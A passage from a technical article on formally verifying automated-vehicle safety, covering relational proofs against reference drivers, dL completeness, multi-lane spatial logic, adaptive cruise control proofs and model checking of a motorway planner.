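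Nagasamudram and colleagues deal with ordinary programs, not differential equations, but the same idea simplifies the cut-in. The proof can consider only reference drivers who wait at least as long as the vehicle, provided that at least one such driver exists. Reference drivers can have delays of up to 1.5 seconds, so this check succeeds for the vehicle with the 1.0-second delay but fails for a vehicle with a delay of 1.6 seconds. For the 1.0-second vehicle, we then have to prove that every such driver collides if the vehicle does.

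A poor filter can make the proof fail, but it cannot make a false requirement provable. If the filter kept only the driver with the 0.5-second delay, the check would succeed. The third step would fail at a gap of 7 metres, where the vehicle collides and this driver does not, even though the lenient reading holds.

The method also requires a progress argument whenever the second program's loop continues running alone. In the cut-in, this can happen if the vehicle has already crashed and the driver has not. Without a progress argument, the proof might rely on a driver's run that never finishes.

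The user decides how to line up the two programs. Running the first to its end before starting the second, as in the dL formula, provides the most information for choosing the witness. But Nagasamudram and colleagues warn that this has a serious drawback for loops, because the invariants must then "remember everything" about the first run. Moving through both loops together usually makes the invariants simpler, but the witness must then be chosen without knowing what comes later.

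A prototype of the tool succeeded on all the relevant test problems from recent papers, and a proof assistant has checked the theory. Using the method in KeYmaera X would require new rules for differential equations and a proof that those rules are sound.

### Why completeness does not make proofs automatic

A logic is complete if every true statement in it has a proof. No version of dL with computer-checkable rules can be complete in this sense, because continuous reachability is undecidable. If one were complete, a computer could decide whether a system reaches its target by searching at the same time for a proof that it does and a proof that it does not, since one of the searches would always succeed.

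Platzer proved a weaker property called relative completeness, which means that every true dL statement can be proved if all true statements about differential equations are taken as axioms. According to the *Overview*, all true statements about systems that change only in discrete steps would also suffice as axioms. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) describes relative completeness as a guarantee that proofs about programs are "no harder" than proofs in the underlying theory. But no algorithm can supply all the true statements about differential equations, so the theorem doesn't provide an automatic prover.

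It does help explain why a proof has failed. If nobody can prove the lenient reading for some vehicle, either the requirement is false, or people have not yet found the right invariant or witness or proved some necessary fact about the motion. The failure does not mean that dL lacks a rule for loops or for combining "every run" with "some run". The invariant may also have to contain programs itself, because it may be impossible to write as a plain formula about real numbers.

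*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) proves completeness without that unattainable starting point, but only for a restricted class of robust reachability statements. Roughly, a robust statement stays true if the numbers in it change slightly. The lenient reading for a vehicle with a delay of exactly 1.5 seconds would probably not qualify, because a slightly longer delay would make it false.

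### Monotonicity

The comparisons that people have proved mostly rely on monotonicity, which means that changing a number in one direction never improves the outcome. Kolčák and colleagues point out that engineers' intuitions are more often right about the direction of such an effect than about its size. Monotonicity can also save a lot of testing. If a longer delay never helps, a manufacturer who sells a car with several brake systems needs to test only the slowest.

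The simplest proofs of this kind do not involve runs. Selvaraj and colleagues compared three of their controllers by the distance at which each would override the requested acceleration. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the controller decides every 0.5 seconds, the requested acceleration is zero, and full braking slows the car at 8 m/s². Requested accelerations can range from −4 to 2 m/s².

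| Controller | Distance at which it intervenes |
|---|---|
| Assumes the highest acceleration that could be requested | 37.8 m |
| Uses the acceleration actually requested | 35.0 m |
| Intervenes once stopping would take more than 4 m/s² | 60.0 m |

KeYmaera X proved that the second controller never needs a larger distance than the other two, for all permitted speeds, accelerations and decision intervals. The proof is pure arithmetic and needs no loop invariant. However, it compares the controllers in the same state, while a comparison of whole runs has to allow for the cars being in different states once one controller has intervened and another has not.

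Monotonicity can also fail where it seems obvious. Suppose a vehicle checks the gap once a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² if the gap is below 8 metres, with a closing speed of 6 m/s as before. From 7.9 metres, it brakes at once and stops closing with 5.5 metres to spare. From 8.2 metres, it waits for the next check, when only 2.2 metres are left, and crashes because it needs 2.4 metres, even though it started further away. Testing only the shorter gap would have missed this crash.

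Monotonicity does hold for the delay in the illustrative cut-in. Suppose two runs start with the same gap and closing speed and brake at the same rate b, but one has a longer delay. The runs are compared at equal gaps, as in the wall example. Both coast at the same speed until one starts braking and becomes the slower of the two. Once both are braking, the square of the closing speed falls by 2b per metre in each run, so the difference between the squares stays the same. The run that braked earlier is therefore never faster at the same gap. From 7 metres, a delay of 0.8 seconds leads to an impact at 1.7 m/s and a delay of 1.0 second to one at 4.6 m/s. With a delay of more than about 1.17 seconds, the impact comes before any braking, at the full 6 m/s.

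This also gives the missing proof that the driver hits the car. If the automated vehicle hits the car at 4.6 m/s, a driver with a longer delay never drives slower than that on the way, so the driver covers the 7 metres in at most about 1.5 seconds.

The argument still works if the vehicle brakes harder than the driver, but it does not settle the comparison if the vehicle also reacts later, because each is then better in one respect. The condition for the lenient reading is therefore the same as with the barrier certificates, that some reference run brakes no earlier and no harder than the vehicle. Reversing the roles again gives the strict reading. Here, though, the proof covers every moment, not just the sampled ones. With symbols in place of numbers, it also covers every such vehicle that brakes at a constant rate after a fixed delay.

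## Motorway traffic with any number of vehicles

The cut-in proofs involve one other car, but a vehicle on a motorway may have a dozen around it, and more can join at every slip road. The set of scenarios is unbounded in three ways, and each needs different treatment.

Mathematics handles continuous parameters such as the gap and the closing speed well, because one inequality can cover all their values. The number of road users is finite but has no maximum, and each extra car adds variables to the model. A proof can still sometimes cover every number of road users at once, if the traffic has enough structure. A proof applies only to its model, so it cannot directly cover events that nobody thought to include, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer.

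### Reservations and claims

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) handles any number of cars by describing a motorway as occupied and free space. In its Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL), every car has a reservation in its lane, which covers the car and its braking distance. A car preparing to change lanes also makes a claim on an equally long space in the neighbouring lane, which corresponds to using the turn signal.

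Formulas describe a car's view, a limited stretch of road around it. The formula re(c) means that car c's reservation fills a piece of lane, cl(c) means the same for its claim, and ⟨φ⟩ means that φ is true somewhere in the view. Traffic is safe if

∀c, d. c ≠ d → ¬⟨ re(c) ∧ re(d) ⟩

or in words, if no two cars' reservations overlap. A car changes lanes as follows:

1. It claims a space in the neighbouring lane.
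2. If the claim overlaps any other car's claim or reservation, it withdraws the claim.
3. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, and now has reservations in both lanes.
4. When it has moved across, it gives up the old lane.

*Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker and Hilscher, 2015) gives an example in which a car has a reservation from position 14 to 27 in one lane and claims the same stretch of the next lane. Another car has a reservation from 3.5 to 15 in that next lane. The claim overlaps this reservation between 14 and 15, so the first car would have to withdraw its claim.

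Hilscher and colleagues prove that traffic that starts safe stays safe forever if every car changes lanes in this way and has a distance controller that keeps reservations apart during ordinary driving. Only the third step of a lane change could create a new overlap, and a car takes it only when its claim is clear. The new reservation covers exactly the same space as the old claim, so it is clear too. The proof picks one car and compares it with any other, "at most two cars at a time", so it holds for any number of cars.

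The theorem relies heavily on the distance controllers, because it assumes the properties of braking and acceleration that would be difficult to prove. It also assumes that cars can see each other's braking distances. In a second version, a car sees only the physical size of the others and asks the car behind it in the target lane for help. That car checks that its own reservation does not reach the first car's claim, agrees, and keeps others from entering the space between them. Both versions concern only safety, so a car that waits forever to change lanes would satisfy them.

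### Why no algorithm can judge every formula

A formula of MLSL is satisfiable if some traffic situation makes it true. Linker and Hilscher proved that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula in an extension of MLSL that can measure lengths.

The proof again uses two-counter machines. It constructs a formula that is true only if a single snapshot of traffic contains a complete run of the machine, with position along the road standing for time. Each step of the computation takes up a stretch of road of length 5k, divided into five equal parts: a start marker, the first counter, a separator, the second counter and another separator. The lane represents the machine's current state, and the number of reservations in a counter's part is that counter's value. When a step adds one to a counter, the formula requires all of that counter's reservations to reappear exactly 5k further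 along, with one more after them. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine for every machine.

A counter value of a million requires a million cars within a length of k. The logic allows this because it sets no limit on the number of cars and no minimum for their length. The problem remains undecidable if lengths are known only approximately, and even if the logic cannot measure length at all.

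People can still prove particular formulas. Linker and Hilscher provide proof rules for the extended logic and use them to show that no car changes lanes without signalling first. Ody (2017), in *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information*, shows how to check recorded traffic by translating a finite run and a formula into arithmetic on real numbers, which is decidable. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (2023) reports what it calls a minor decidability result for a version of MLSL with time.

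#### Limiting what a car can sense

One remedy for the impossible traffic jams is to limit the number of cars in view, since a real car can track only so many others. With at most n cars, "some car" can be written out as "car 1 or car 2 or … or car n", and the formula again becomes arithmetic on real numbers. An algorithm can then decide whether any situation with at most n cars makes it true.

When a car samples the state of a finite number of surrounding cars in real time, it is decidable whether a sample of a given size is enough to determine safely whether a formula is true. For example, a sample of four cars can never confirm that five are in view. A designer can therefore find out in advance whether a car will be able to evaluate the conditions in its own lane-change rules. This question is narrower than satisfiability, which remains undecidable when the number of cars is unlimited.

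Physical limits on the number of cars in view would not alone make the calculation practical. A view that extends 200 metres in each direction over three lanes has room for about 400 cars of 3 metres each, bumper to bumper, which is a large number for an algorithm with a doubly exponential worst case.

### Cruise control for any number of cars

In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved much of what Hilscher and colleagues assume about distance controllers. Their model includes continuous motion because they used differential dynamic logic, in an extension that can quantify over cars.

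They start with two cars in one lane. All cars can brake at b or harder, and none can brake harder than B. With x for position and v for speed, car 1 is safely behind car 2 if

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

This means that car 1 would stop behind car 2 even if car 2 braked as hard as possible and car 1 braked as weakly as possible. The car behind may choose any acceleration as long as this will still be true when it can next react, at most ε seconds later. Otherwise it must brake, or stay still if it has already stopped.

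This requires less space than keeping whole braking distances apart. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop, so under MLSL it would need at least that much free road ahead. In the cruise-control model, if both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, braking is always at 7.5 m/s² and ε is half a second, the car behind may accelerate at 2 m/s² whenever the gap is more than 19.3 metres.

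Extending the proof to a whole lane requires ruling out chain reactions. If car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3, then

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) < x₂ + v₂²/(2B) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2b) < x₃ + v₃²/(2B).

The middle step holds because b is no larger than B. Car 1 is therefore also safely behind car 3 and, by repeating the argument, safely behind every car ahead. Reaction delays don't add up along the line, since each car leaves enough room for its own delay.

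Loos and colleagues then let cars appear in a lane and disappear from it at any time. A car may appear only where it is safely behind the car ahead and safely in front of the car behind. They model a lane change as a car appearing in the new lane, existing in both lanes for a while, and then disappearing from the old one. The final theorem covers any finite number of cars and lanes.

The proof for the whole motorway reduces to a proof about pairs of cars, because every collision involves a pair and each car only has to respond to the one directly ahead. The motorway proof therefore doesn't need to repeat the calculations about motion, and an engineer who changes the controller needs a new proof only for two cars.

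The theorem depends on strong assumptions: the lanes are straight, sensors are accurate, and every car uses a verified controller and learns within ε seconds which car is ahead. The rule for appearing in a lane also excludes most of the situations in which the comparative requirement matters. If the car behind is travelling at 25 m/s, the car cutting in is travelling at 19 m/s, and both brake at 7.5 m/s², the rule requires a gap of more than 17.6 metres. A human driver who cuts in at 7 metres breaks the rule, so the theorem no longer applies.

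### Why a comparison does not split into pairs

The following examples do not come from any of these papers. A car cuts in 5 metres ahead, with a closing speed of 6 m/s as before. Braking alone cannot prevent a collision, since even the quickest reference driver needs 5.4 metres. Suppose the reference driver instead swerves into the left lane, where a third car is driving alongside, while the automated vehicle brakes and stays in its lane.

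| | Car that cuts in | Car alongside | Any collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | avoids it | hits it | yes |
| Automated vehicle | hits it | avoids it | yes |
| Verdict on the vehicle | fails | passes | passes |

The vehicle hits the first car, which the driver avoids only by hitting the second. The vehicle is required to avoid a collision only if the driver has no collision at all, so it meets the requirement, although it would fail a comparison that considered only the first car.

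Here the pairwise check is too strict. It cannot be too lenient as long as all three cars stay in the scenario, because if the vehicle passes the check for every other car, the driver can also hit any car that the vehicle hits. But a proof about two cars at a time leaves the third car out of the scenario, and this can hide a real failure.

Suppose the gap is 9 metres and the reference driver brakes after 0.5 seconds, which is early enough. The automated vehicle always swerves left when a car cuts in, without checking the lane. It passes the two-car check with the car that cuts in because the swerve works, and the one with the car alongside because it does not swerve. With both cars present, it hits the one alongside, while the reference driver hits neither.

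Even if steering were banned, a tailgater could hit a driver who brakes hard enough to miss the car ahead. The reduction works if the vehicle and the driver both stay in their lane and respond only to the car ahead, and the cars behind keep their distance. The two-car proof by barrier certificate then applies however many cars are further ahead, as long as the car directly ahead moves the same way in both runs.

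### Checking the planner's own code

These theorems are about controllers small enough to write on a page. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2022), a review of formal methods for making automated vehicles obey traffic rules, leaves out the code inside the vehicle and traffic networks with several vehicles. But a well-designed vehicle can still crash because of a mistake in its code.

In work published in 2024, König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, model-checked part of a real planner while Bosch and the Volkswagen software company Cariad were developing it. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake and change lanes on motorways. They checked the logic for changing to the faster lane, more than 1,000 lines of C++, which their tools translated automatically into a formal model. They connected this to a model of the surrounding traffic:

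- There are three straight lanes, all in the same direction.
- Time advances in steps of one second.
- The other cars choose whole-number accelerations from −8 to 6 m/s², and can start or abandon lane changes.
- The planner has perfect information, and the vehicle carries out its decisions perfectly.

The model also excludes any behaviour by other drivers that would lead to a collision the vehicle could not avoid by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². This has much the same effect as comparing the vehicle with a reference driver who has no reaction time. Because the comparison is built into the traffic model, the requirement itself, that the vehicle never hits a car in front of it, is a trace property.

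The planner failed in two ways. In the first, it tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car pulled out and accelerated while another further ahead braked hard, the planner's vehicle accelerated into the braking car. In the other, the vehicle signalled and waited for two seconds before moving into the middle lane. The planner checked only one lane across, so it missed a car merging into the same space from the far side. In MLSL, the two cars' claims would have overlapped and at least one of them would have had to withdraw. König and colleagues reproduced both crashes in a simulation with the full driving software.

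Keeping a large enough following distance is a better solution to the first fault than tracking more cars, because the vehicle can then stop for whatever appears. König and colleagues point out that however many cars the planner tracks, they can all pull out of the way and reveal one more that is standing still.

The time needed depends on the number of other cars and on whether the search has a limited length.

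| Other cars | Limited search | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | about 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

The figures are times for finding a crash in a faulty planner, and they include only searches that finished. Some unlimited searches with three or four cars ran for weeks without an answer. Proving that a planner has no such faults requires an unlimited search. König and colleagues proved this for a repaired planner of about 100 lines, a simplified stand-in for the real one, but they consider it unclear what the proof means for a real vehicle.

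Adding more than two other cars revealed no new faults, and four or five were among the highest estimates of how many are needed on a straight three-lane motorway. These estimates rest on engineers' judgement. Unlike the proofs for cruise control, this method has no theorem that extends a result from four cars to five.

A full comparison would also need to model the reference driver, with a separate position and speed. That would probably be manageable if the driver's reactions were fixed, but allowing a range of possible reactions would bring back the difficulties of checking "there is".

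### Learned planners

The same toolchain could in principle accept a neural network written in C++. König and colleagues consider this currently infeasible because of the running time and because small numerical differences can change a network's output. They therefore do not state how large a network the method could handle. A formal traffic model can still generate varied simulator scenarios for a learned planner, but this tests the planner rather than proving that it meets a requirement.

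Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove that a simple controller overrides it in time. Selvaraj and colleagues' controllers work this way. The cruise-control model similarly allows the car behind any acceleration while the distance is safe.

In the illustrative cut-in, suppose a learned planner is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the other car cuts in, and the override takes one second to respond before braking at 7.5 m/s². During that second the closing speed rises from 6 to 8 m/s and the gap shrinks by 7.0 metres. Braking takes another 4.3 metres. The vehicle therefore needs 11.3 metres, just under the 11.4 metres that the slowest reference driver needs, so it meets the lenient reading at this closing speed whatever else the network has learned. If the planner could accelerate at 3 m/s², the vehicle would need 12.9 metres and fail.

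The calculation assumes that the vehicle's sensors detect the other car at once, much as König and colleagues assume perfect information.

### Events that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated driving functions, calls for as few unsafe scenarios as possible, both known and unknown. Model checking can discover some of the unknown ones. König and colleagues' model checker found a scenario in which a car pulls out and reveals another one braking, although nobody had specified that sequence in advance. It found the sequence by combining moves that the other cars were allowed to make. It could not have found a mattress in the road or a car driving the wrong way, because the model contained neither.

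A broader model can cover some events without naming them. For example, it could include an object of any size that appears anywhere in the lane and moves in any way. No vehicle could then meet a plain ban on collisions, because the object might appear one metre ahead. The comparative requirement is more workable because it allows a collision when the reference driver would also have hit the object. If the vehicle always brakes for an object at least as early and as hard as the slowest driver, a single proof covers mattresses, tyres and deer.

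Such a proof needs a driver model for objects in general, which the three scenario types in UN Regulation 157 don't provide. Drivers don't brake equally hard for a deer and a plastic bag, and braking hard for a bag can cause a rear-end crash. The proof also assumes that the vehicle detects the object, but a learned vision system is most likely to miss unfamiliar objects. A proof about the model can't show how often that happens on real roads, so the evidence has to come from driving.
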